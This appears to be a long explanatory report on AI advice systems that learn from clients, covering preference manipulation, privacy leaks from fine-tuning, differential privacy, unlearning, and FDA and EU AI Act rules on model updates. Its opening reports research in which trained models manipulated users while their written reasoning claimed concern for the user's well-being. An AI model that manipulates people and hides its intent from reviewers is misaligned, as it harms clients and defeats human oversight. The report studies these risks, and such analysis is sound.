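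The researchers call this feedback unrealistic, but investing can produce similar feedback. A client who takes too much risk in a rising market has a good experience at first, and may credit the assistant that encouraged her.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so keeping training exchanges short did not prevent manipulation. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to change that.

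The model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. It almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user's well-being, even when it also described manipulating her. A reviewer looking for a stated intention to harm clients would usually have found a stated intention to help them.

Williams and colleagues also point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. This is another reason to have qualified advisers judge answers, provided the assistant has no information about those advisers.

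These experiments show that the incentive affects language models, but they did not test a path-specific objective as a remedy. The evidence for that remedy comes from much simpler simulations.

### Which version of the client should judge the advice?

The worked example depends on the phrase "after a neutral conversation". Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the client's tolerance would be after such a conversation. The firm can simulate what would happen if a trusted policy advised her, apply a rule for how tolerance usually changes, or use her tolerance at the start. They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires the firm to predict the policy's effects well. The firm cannot observe the same client after both the actual conversation and the neutral one. Once effects build up over several steps, experiments alone cannot separate the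 paths of influence, so the firm needs a simulation or further assumptions.

Even a perfect prediction would leave the question of whose judgement should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be useful. Four of them correspond to choices an advisory firm might make:

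| Tolerance used to judge the advice | Problem |
|---|---|
| Her tolerance at each moment | The assistant can gain by making her easier to please |
| Her tolerance at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her tolerance at the start | The assistant may hold her to a view she has good reason to change |
| The tolerance she would have had without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for improving her understanding |

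Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can make the first problem worse. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step −100 and each later step +100, so the influence yields a net gain from the third step. An assistant could similarly accept one bad rating for an uncomfortable conversation about risk if it led to years of good ratings. A shorter period is not always safer, because some influence raises ratings immediately and does harm later.

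The more basic difficulty is that good advice can change what a client wants. The retirement client may feel comfortable with risk only because she has never worked out what a fall in share prices would cost her. If the assistant shows her that a 30% fall could reduce her savings by £46,000, she may reasonably want less risk. A path-specific objective would penalise this good advice if it scored the more cautious portfolio against her earlier, uninformed risk tolerance. Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They prefer the first because good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's preferences.

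Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence if every version of the person would consider the outcome at least as good as having no system. The client would probably want to know about the £46,000 whether she felt bold or nervous, so the explanation would pass. Talking her into more risk would fail if her more cautious self would rather have had no adviser at all. But the versions may disagree so much that the system's only option is to do nothing, which a firm with a duty to advise can't always choose.

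A practical answer is to include the explanation in the neutral conversation. Compliance reviewers could approve a standard discussion that shows possible gains and losses in pounds, describes the effect on retirement income and recommends nothing. The client's risk tolerance after this discussion would become the baseline. The firm could also ask her to explain what she might lose, so that it has evidence that she understands as well as agrees.

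Such a conversation may still not be neutral. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to support participants' thinking without recommending an action or advocating any values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations from the same models.

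People who had talked to any of the models gave personal interests more priority over their relations with others than the readers did. The differences ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations and came mainly from values such as personal success. The differences had almost disappeared by the next task. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far their values moved, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the shift.

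The study did not involve investments, and the effect was brief. But a client can move her savings within minutes. A firm could therefore give the standard explanation as fixed text and ask her to confirm any increase in risk on another day.

### Whether style is safe to adapt

One proposal is to let the assistant learn how each client likes things explained, while the firm fixes the content of the advice. This does not make the system safe, because experiments have long shown that wording affects decisions.

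In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One response was certain to save 200 people, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when the same results were described as deaths.

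Presentation also affects retirement saving. In 1999 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler showed university employees charts of the range of past returns on shares and on safer investments. Employees who saw one-year returns chose to put about 40% of their savings in shares, while those who saw thirty-year returns chose about 90%. On the retirement client's £200,000, that is a difference of about £100,000. Both charts were accurate, so a check for false statements would have passed either one. Software that learned which chart led each client to accept its recommendation would be learning to set that client's risk tolerance.

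Personal information can make a language model more persuasive. In an experiment reported by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in 2025, 900 people debated social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without those details, its persuasiveness was not statistically distinguishable from a human's. GPT-4 could choose different arguments for different people, so the experiment tested more than style. But an assistant that is allowed to choose its own examples and emphasis has much the same freedom.

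Tone can matter too. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and that this shift lasted when they later decided alone. They also cite a study in which an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

Some adaptation of style is still reasonable. The assistant can use the client's preferred language, larger type or simpler words, and can shorten its answers if it keeps the warnings. It can show amounts in pounds if it does so for both gains and losses. Compliance reviewers should decide how to set the features that can influence a decision, and the assistant should not adapt them to individual clients. These features include the order of gains and losses, the period a chart covers, the comparison it shows, and how confident or urgent the advice sounds.

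How the system learns a style matters as much as the style itself. A client who asks for shorter answers has stated a preference. If the system instead finds that she accepts more recommendations when answers are short, it has learned what moves her. The firm can let the first kind of learning happen automatically but should forbid the second.

A firm that is unsure whether a feature affects what people choose can test it on volunteers making hypothetical choices. It would randomly assign each volunteer one version of the wording and compare how many in each group choose the riskier portfolio. If about 40% normally do, the firm needs roughly 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 45%. A feature that changes the choice is part of the advice and needs the same review as the rest of it.

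### When the firm gains from persuasion

So far the reward has been the client's satisfaction, but the firm may also profit from what she chooses. A path-specific objective would not remove the incentive to recommend more profitable choices, because revenue can affect the reward without passing through her risk tolerance. In the worked example, the fitted portfolio scores 0.15 higher than the bolder plan. If the bolder plan uses funds with higher charges, and the firm's revenue adds more than 0.15 to that plan's score, the assistant will recommend the bolder plan again.

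The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, tried to address such conflicts with a rule it proposed in July 2023. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the SEC wanted to stop firms using predictive technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor. According to Swan and Appelman's *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (2025), the rule would have required firms to evaluate the conflicts of interest in their use of such technology. Firms would then have had to eliminate any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors', or neutralise its effect, because disclosing it would not have been enough. They would also have had to keep written policies and records.

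According to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, a law firm's summary, the proposal covered algorithms, models and even correlation matrices (tables showing how closely investments move together). An ordinary spreadsheet could therefore have been covered. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, called the requirements broad and prescriptive. The institute argued that they could discourage innovation and make it harder for firms to serve clients. The complaint about breadth is fair, since a spreadsheet doesn't learn which message will persuade a particular client. A narrower rule could have covered only systems that adapt their messages to investors' responses.

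The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. According to its notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC does not intend to issue a final version and would have to publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

Older duties still apply. Writing in Law360 (2026), the lawyer Theodore Edwards explains that US investment advisers must eliminate conflicts of interest, such as a model that optimises for the adviser's revenue, or disclose them fully and obtain the client's informed consent. Saying only that the firm "may use AI" is unlikely to be sufficient disclosure if AI plays a material role in its work. A firm that bought its model from a supplier may discover a conflict only by testing the model's output. US brokers must still act in their clients' best interest, and the FCA imposes a similar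 duty on the UK firm in the example.

The option to disclose is the main difference from the withdrawn proposal, but it suits a learning system badly. Although the firm can tell a client that it earns more from some funds, it can't easily describe a method of persuasion that its software will discover next month and use differently on each client. A system that persuades well may also be good at getting a client's consent.

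The firm should therefore keep revenue, sales and clients' acceptance of recommendations out of every reward that shapes advice and every test it uses to choose between versions of the system. It should also keep the system's objective fixed.

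## Keeping one client's information out of another client's advice

An assistant that never tries to influence its clients can still reveal one client's private information to another. The retirement client told the firm about her £9,000 pension so that it could advise her. If the assistant repeats the figure to a former colleague of hers, the firm has broken her confidence, even if the colleague gets good advice.

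### How the information gets across

One client's information can reach another client's advice through an entry in a shared library, which is the easiest route to understand. Suppose software turns a client's correction into a note that a 58-year-old who left the employer's finance team will receive £9,000 a year. The note leaves out her name, but anyone who worked with her could recognise her.

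Training can also reveal her words to other clients. A model trained on her conversation becomes more likely to repeat its wording, and may produce her figure when somebody else types something similar. Staff can't search the model's weights for her details the way they can search a library.

Totals can also reveal a client's information, even if nobody stores a sentence about her. Suppose the assistant tells clients how many members of their pension scheme have asked for more risk. If she mentions to a colleague that she has just written to the assistant, and he sees the total rise from 4 to 5 that day, he can work out what she asked for. Learned behaviour can reveal information in a similar way. If the assistant starts asking everyone from one small employer about redundancy, those employees can guess that a colleague has mentioned it.

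### How much fine-tuned models remember

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) measured how often personal details leak through training in medical and legal advice. They took real questions from online forums, added invented personal details, and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on the resulting conversations. They then tried to recover each person's details from her name alone. In the medical data, their top 50 guesses included the correct email address in 15.85% of attempts, the correct city in 15.74%, and the correct date of birth in 0.19%. With only five guesses, the figures were 4.64%, 2.48% and 0.10%.

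Some of these successes were guesses, since email addresses often contain the owner's name, and the figures don't subtract what the original model would have guessed. The attack also needed the probability of each possible next word, which a chat window doesn't normally show. But attackers who knew more about a person could recover more, and the people most curious about a client's pension, such as a former husband, may already know a lot about her.

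Structured records carry a similar risk. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied booking assistants that learn to summarise each user's wishes in named fields, much like a client profile. In the best case, 67% of the single values the attack ranked highest came from real training conversations. When the attackers already had part of a summary, this rose to 100% for single values, and the figure for complete summaries was over 70%. These percentages measure how often the attack's top guesses were right, and the share of users exposed could be much smaller.

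Zhang and colleagues assumed that the users' own messages were safe, because training rewarded the model only for predicting the summaries and replies. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examined fine-tuning on documents in which names appeared only in the input, including 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Fine-tuning made a small model much more confident about the patients' names. Given the preceding text and a name's first letter, a model with 1 billion weights completed 91 names correctly, up from 25 before fine-tuning, though both totals covered only 15 different names. The total for a model with 8 billion weights fell from 83 to 48. How often a name appeared in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the small model produced it, so a firm can't assume that a detail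 is safe because it appears only once.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, looked for the causes. They split the training data in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each token x:

advantage = log p(x) − log p_ref(x)

Here p comes from the model that trained on the record in question, and p_ref comes from the other model. Both models can learn that pensions usually pay monthly, so the difference for that fact is close to zero. If only one model assigns a high probability to "£9,000" after the client's name, that model has memorised her figure.

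Memorisation was worse with small datasets and high learning rates, and it kept growing long after the model had stopped improving on new examples. Ending training when that improvement stopped prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare details that are hard to predict. A pension figure is one such detail, because nothing else in the conversation determines it and the model can predict it only by storing it. The researchers then penalised any token whose advantage passed a threshold, which brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of performance, on models of up to 8 billion weights. The method looks promising for advisory firms because nobody has to label the sensitive words first, but it doesn't formally guarantee that a particular client's details are safe.

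### What lawyers must do before using a tool that learns

The legal profession has the most explicit rule on this problem. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most US states base their binding rules on the ABA's model rules. Under Rule 1.6, a lawyer generally may not reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent. Opinion 512 says a "self-learning" tool could later disclose, directly or indirectly, the client information a lawyer enters, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering it.

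This applies even if only lawyers at the same firm use the tool. A colleague could receive the information in an answer and pass it to another client without realising where it came from. The tool could also reveal information about a case to lawyers the firm had deliberately kept away from it.

To get consent, the lawyer has to explain why she wants to use the tool, what information it would receive, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool would help the case. A general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer does not need consent to ask the tool a question if she enters no information about the case.

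State guidance since then has differed on when consent is necessary. Under the Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505*, lawyers should not use consumer AI tools if they can't reasonably assure confidentiality. For tools built for legal work, they must understand the contract and keep up with changes to it, and a supplier's promise of confidentiality is not enough by itself. California updated its guidance in May 2026, as Dent (2026) reports in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*. Lawyers there may not enter confidential information into any AI tool without informed consent to the risks, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*. The Illinois ARDC, which disciplines lawyers in that state, is more relaxed. It notes in a guide that lawyers have not typically needed consent to process client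 information through an outside supplier, and considers it plausible that the same will hold for generative AI.

Opinion 512 fits the risk better than either state's position. A supplier that only stores a document doesn't show it to other customers, but a tool that learns from the document might reveal its contents to them. "Self-learning" should include shared memory and automatic library entries, because these can disclose a client's information even when the model's weights don't change.

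A provider's terms on training can also affect a client's legal protection. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents that a defendant had prepared with the consumer version of the chatbot Claude. One of his reasons was that the provider's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to others.

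### Financial advisers and doctors

US financial firms work under a weaker consent rule. The SEC's Regulation S-P requires brokers and investment advisers to protect customers' records. They must usually tell customers and let them opt out before sharing private information with an unaffiliated company, with exceptions for companies that provide services to the firm. The rule mainly covers sharing outside the firm, so it applies less to a firm that trains its own model. In the UK, financial advisers owe clients a common-law duty of confidence and have duties under data-protection law.

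Medical privacy rules depend on how patients' records are used. The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, lets hospitals and doctors use the records for treatment, payment and running the service without asking each time. A supplier may use them only as its contract and HIPAA allow. It usually needs each patient's authorisation to train a general product on the records, unless identifying details are removed first. HIPAA allows this to be done either by deleting 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. In the UK, the General Medical Council tells doctors to use anonymised information for purposes other than a patient's care whenever practicable.

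A firm that serves all three professions could apply the lawyers' rule to all of them. It is the only one of the three rules that requires consent before a client's information enters a tool that learns from it.

### When a firm may train on conversations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version apply to every kind of adviser. They require a firm to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbid reusing it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Advising the retirement client and training a model that advises other people are different purposes. Whether they are compatible depends on how closely they are connected, what the client would expect, how sensitive her data is, and how the reuse could affect her.

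The firm also needs a legal basis for the training. It can ask for the client's consent, or argue that its legitimate interests outweigh hers, in which case she has a right to object. Health information needs a further justification, such as explicit consent. Valid consent must be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Letting the assistant remember her pension does not mean she has agreed to training, so the firm should ask about each separately and advise her just as well if she refuses training.

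A client can ask the firm to erase her data. Financial rules may require the firm to keep records of its advice for years, and the GDPR allows it to keep what the law requires. The firm may therefore have to store a conversation that it can no longer use for training, so its database must record permission for storage and permission for training separately.

China's regulators proposed a stricter rule for services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Geopolitechs explains in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* that the draft generally prohibited training on users' interactions or sensitive personal information without separate consent. Most consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' data by default and let them opt out, so the change would be costly for developers.

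The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five agencies issued them jointly. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the rules supplement China's existing rules on training data. A provider should check the final wording on consent, since the separate-consent rule above comes from the draft. A plain pension assistant would probably fall outside the rules, but one with a friendly persona that comforts worried clients might not.

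### How OpenAI separates health and financial data

OpenAI added health and personal-finance features to ChatGPT in 2026, and its terms for the two differ. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the health feature launched in January as a separate space, and conversations there do not train OpenAI's foundation models. In an earlier help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI promised to keep health chats, memories and files separate from the rest of ChatGPT.

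OpenAI has since relaxed part of that separation. In the current *Health in ChatGPT*, users can ask about their connected medical records anywhere in the product. If memory is on, those conversations can create memories that personalise other chats, although the records do not create memories directly. Users who want to keep these conversations separate can set up a project with its own memory.

The finance feature followed on 15 May, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*. The table compares the health terms with those in OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*.

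| | Health | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | None if the conversation uses connected data | Follows the user's general training setting |
| Memory | Can personalise chats on other subjects | A separate set of memories for financial conversations |
| Synced data after disconnecting | Deleted within 30 days | Deleted within 30 days |
| What stays after disconnecting | Past conversations | Past conversations and financial memories |

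Health data is better protected from being used in training, while financial data has the more clearly separated memory. The difference in training is hard to justify on privacy grounds, since a model can memorise a pension balance as easily as a blood-test result. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser and that the consumer health feature is not for clinical use, so users should not assume that the professional duties described above apply.

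Deletion takes several steps. A user who disconnects her bank still has to delete the conversations that mention her balance, and OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not erase the memories it produced.

The same post says that OpenAI does not train on content from its Team and Enterprise business customers. An advisory firm should insist on such terms, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users among the main sources for building its models. But these terms cover only the supplier's training, so the firm can still expose one client's information to another through its own fine-tuning or its shared library.

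### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what a system releases. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model or publishing a total. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

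A small ε means the results would be almost equally likely with or without her data. δ allows for a very small probability that the limit fails.

The running total of requests for more risk shows how this works. The true figure is 4 without the client's request and 5 with it. Before showing it, the firm adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which gives a guarantee with δ = 0. At ε = 0.5, the noise moves the total up or down by 2 on average. Suppose her colleague knows about all the other requests and thinks there is a 50% chance that she made one. Whatever total he sees, his confidence can rise to at most

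e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 62%

With an exact total, he would have known for certain. If the firm publishes a second total with fresh noise, the two together have an ε of 1, and the limit rises to 73%. If the firm updated the total daily, she would soon have little protection.

During training, the software limits how far each example can move the weights at each step, then adds noise. Szep and colleagues used values of ε from 2 to 8. At ε = 2, the same colleague could be at most 88% confident. At ε = 8, the limit rises to 99.97%, so the formal guarantee gives almost no protection. Noise can still make practical attacks harder. On the hospital records, it reduced one measure of how often the model produced patients' names by over 60%, though training was unstable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

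The guarantee also has several limits. If it covers single conversations and the client has had 40, the combined ε can be 40 times as large. It does not hide facts about groups, so if many members report that their scheme pays about £9,000, a colleague may infer the client's pension from theirs. It also does not protect text outside the weights, so noise added in training makes no difference if software puts the client's memory notes into another client's input.

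### Why deleting a record does not change the model

If the client withdraws her consent, the firm can delete her conversation from the training data within seconds. The model stays the same. At each step t, training changes the weights θ according to an example xₜ:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ)

Here ℓ is the model's error on the example, ∇ℓ is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If her conversation was example 100, it changed the weights used to calculate step 101 and, through them, every later step. The firm can't undo this by subtracting step 100, because the later steps would also have been different without her conversation.

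The sure way to remove a client's data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that reduces the retraining, in which the developer divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each. With 20 equal parts, deleting one person's record means retraining one model on 5% of the data. But each model learns from fewer examples, which can make the combined system less accurate.

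Developers can also train a model to stop producing certain information, but a model that no longer repeats a fact may still contain traces of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, studied models that had learned people's email addresses and then become less likely to reveal them after training on other text. Further fine-tuning, without any genuine private records, raised the share of addresses that could be recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the same fine-tuning raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had once seen the addresses, and had no effect in one that never had. Deliberate unlearning made recovery much harder, so it is worth doing, but the firm should still test for leaks again after every update, because an ordinary update might bring back information that an earlier test did not find.

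Regulators sometimes order companies to delete the model as well as the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those people's photos and the models it had built from customers' photos. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that a regulator may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully.

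Such an order could take the retirement assistant away from every client because of how the firm had used a few clients' data. The firm should therefore forbid automatic training on raw conversations. If it trains on reviewed examples with clients' consent, it can keep what the model learns from them in a small set of added weights, as LoRA does, and record whose data went into each version. When a client withdraws consent, the firm can discard those weights and train new ones without her data, leaving the underlying model unchanged.

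## Changes approved in advance under medical device law and the EU AI Act

A firm that retrains its model and corrects its library several times a year can't wait for a regulator to approve each new version. Makers of medical devices faced this problem early. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again.

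In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option. They can describe future changes in their original application and, if the FDA authorises the description, make those changes later without a new application. The FDA calls this description a "predetermined change control plan".

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), its guidance for AI devices, recommends that a plan have three parts, covering the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The details below come from the December 2024 version, which explains the same three parts at length.

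### The three parts of the FDA's plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the manufacturer wants to make. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

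Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) explained in an FDA webinar, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, how a plan would work for an example imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor examines a patient. The system comes packaged with an imaging drug. The manufacturer wanted to retrain the software to find lesions faster. Its plan allowed this if sensitivity (the share of real lesions the software finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked) stayed above set levels.

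The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- Data management: where new data will come from, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people and software doing the training.
- Retraining: which parts of the software may change, and what will trigger retraining.
- Performance evaluation: the tests, and the results that count as a pass.
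- Update procedures: how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them, and how it will watch for problems afterwards.

In the webinar's example, retraining made image processing 20% faster, and accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the original version. The manufacturer could therefore release the new version without applying again, provided it documented the change. If a new version fails its tests because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version.

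The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. This prevents a gradual decline that comparisons with the previous version alone would miss. Suppose an advisory firm approves a monthly update if the share of answers containing a required warning drops by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. After twelve updates, that share could fall from 99% to 93%, although every update passed.

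In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device and explains how the tests control the risks. The manufacturer also assesses how the changes affect one another and what happens if all of them are made, because changes that are safe separately can be harmful together, as OpenAI found when it combined several promising changes in one GPT-4o update.

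### Automatic and local changes

The description of modifications must also state who or what makes each change. A change is manual if a person must act, review or decide before it takes effect, and automatic if software makes it without those steps. The FDA also calls automatic changes continuous learning. It will consider plans that include them, but it recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries on what the software may do and discuss those boundaries with the agency early. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review of medical AI rules, notes that a plan under the August 2025 guidance does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

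The plan must state whether each change will be the same on every device (which the FDA calls global) or differ between hospitals or patients (local). For a local change, the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify it. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to make changes, which can range from once a year or less to continuously.

In an advisory system, all clients share a global change, while a local change can be specific to one client. Local changes are harder to test because they can create as many versions of the system as there are clients. The firm can't test every version, so it has to test the updating procedure and the limits on what that procedure may alter.

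### When a manufacturer has to apply again

A significant change needs a new application if the plan doesn't include it. In the imaging example, the manufacturer also wanted to release a version for a different dose of the drug. Its plan covered only faster detection, and a new dose could affect safety, so the manufacturer had to apply again.

Even a change that is in the plan will probably need a new application if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol, for instance by skipping a test or missing a pass mark. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application. Otherwise a manufacturer could get a strict plan authorised and relax it afterwards. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having the device classed as "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek to seize the device or get a court order against the company.

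Minor changes that never needed an application still don't need one. The manufacturer only has to document them.

### Few devices have a plan

Most manufacturers have not taken up the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers identified 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The study covered more than half of all AI devices the FDA has authorised, if the total is about 1,450, as stated in *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs that quotes the Congressional Research Service. The researchers called the low number a missed opportunity and could not identify what deterred manufacturers. They found that 72% of the plans had all four elements they were looking for, including a plan for notifying users.

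Eglovitch doesn't say whether any of the 43 devices learns continuously in use. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a more cautious method, used to update Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Fibresolve is a locked device, so it does not learn between releases. Its developers retrained it under an authorised plan and held the new version to the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. They used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not worse for particular groups of patients.

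This example supports planned retraining followed by a test, but it does not show that a device can safely learn from each patient as it goes. A lung-scan classifier is also not much like a chatbot, whose possible answers nobody can list in advance. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's conference summary, reports that the FDA is open to considering changes based on generative AI.

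### Health chatbots outside device law

The FDA's plans apply only to software that is legally a medical device. Whether software is a device depends mainly on its intended use, which the FDA judges from the maker's claims and other evidence. A chatbot sold to diagnose skin cancer or set a patient's insulin dose would normally be a device.

A chatbot that encourages exercise or better sleep without claiming to diagnose or treat a disease is not a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded such software from the definition of a device, along with software for administrative work such as booking appointments. The Act also excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for them. This exclusion doesn't cover a chatbot that gives the same recommendations to patients.

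General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside device law because their makers don't sell them for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people ask them about symptoms. The makers can therefore change the model or its memory without a plan approved in advance. A patient could get the same advice from a regulated chatbot and an unregulated one, but only the regulated chatbot's maker would need the FDA's permission to make a significant change.

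### Which advice is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list, which does not include most advice, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU law.

| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud |
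| Assessing risk or setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Diagnosis or treatment advice from a medical device that needs independent assessment | Yes |
| Helping a judge to research and apply the law | Yes |
| Ordinary legal advice to a client | No |
| Ordinary investment advice | No |

The retirement-savings assistant is therefore not high-risk, and because its firm and clients are in the UK, the Act would not normally apply to it. But if the firm also served EU clients, a new feature could be high-risk. Suppose the assistant began to price annuities, which pay a guaranteed income for life, according to each client's health. EU insurance law treats annuities as life insurance, so the feature would probably be high-risk even though the assistant's investment advice was not.

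The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision have made compliance harder than expected. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amending regulation also allows the Commission to limit particular duties where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection.

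### Substantial modification and learning planned in advance

The provider of a high-risk system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) states explicitly that if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

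Suppose a lender develops a credit-scoring system that retrains each month on borrowers' repayments. In its first assessment, the lender records this schedule, a minimum accuracy, and a limit of two percentage points on the difference in error rates between men and women. A monthly update that stays within these limits needs no new assessment. If an update raises the difference to five points, it goes beyond what the lender planned and is probably a substantial modification. Using the system to price life insurance would change its purpose, even with the same weights.

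Learning that is planned in advance can still produce unfair results. The lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If an early version wrongly refuses most applicants from one town, the people it refused leave no repayment records to reveal the mistake, and the next version trains without them. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs, and to take measures against any loops that remain. The lender could, for example, have staff reconsider a random sample of refused applications and approve the sound ones.

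The Act is less precise than the FDA about how to plan a model's learning. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a paper on compliance for medical systems, points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about predetermined changes. A provider might therefore write only that its model "will improve with use". The FDA's approach is better because an assessor can't test a plan that permits any change.

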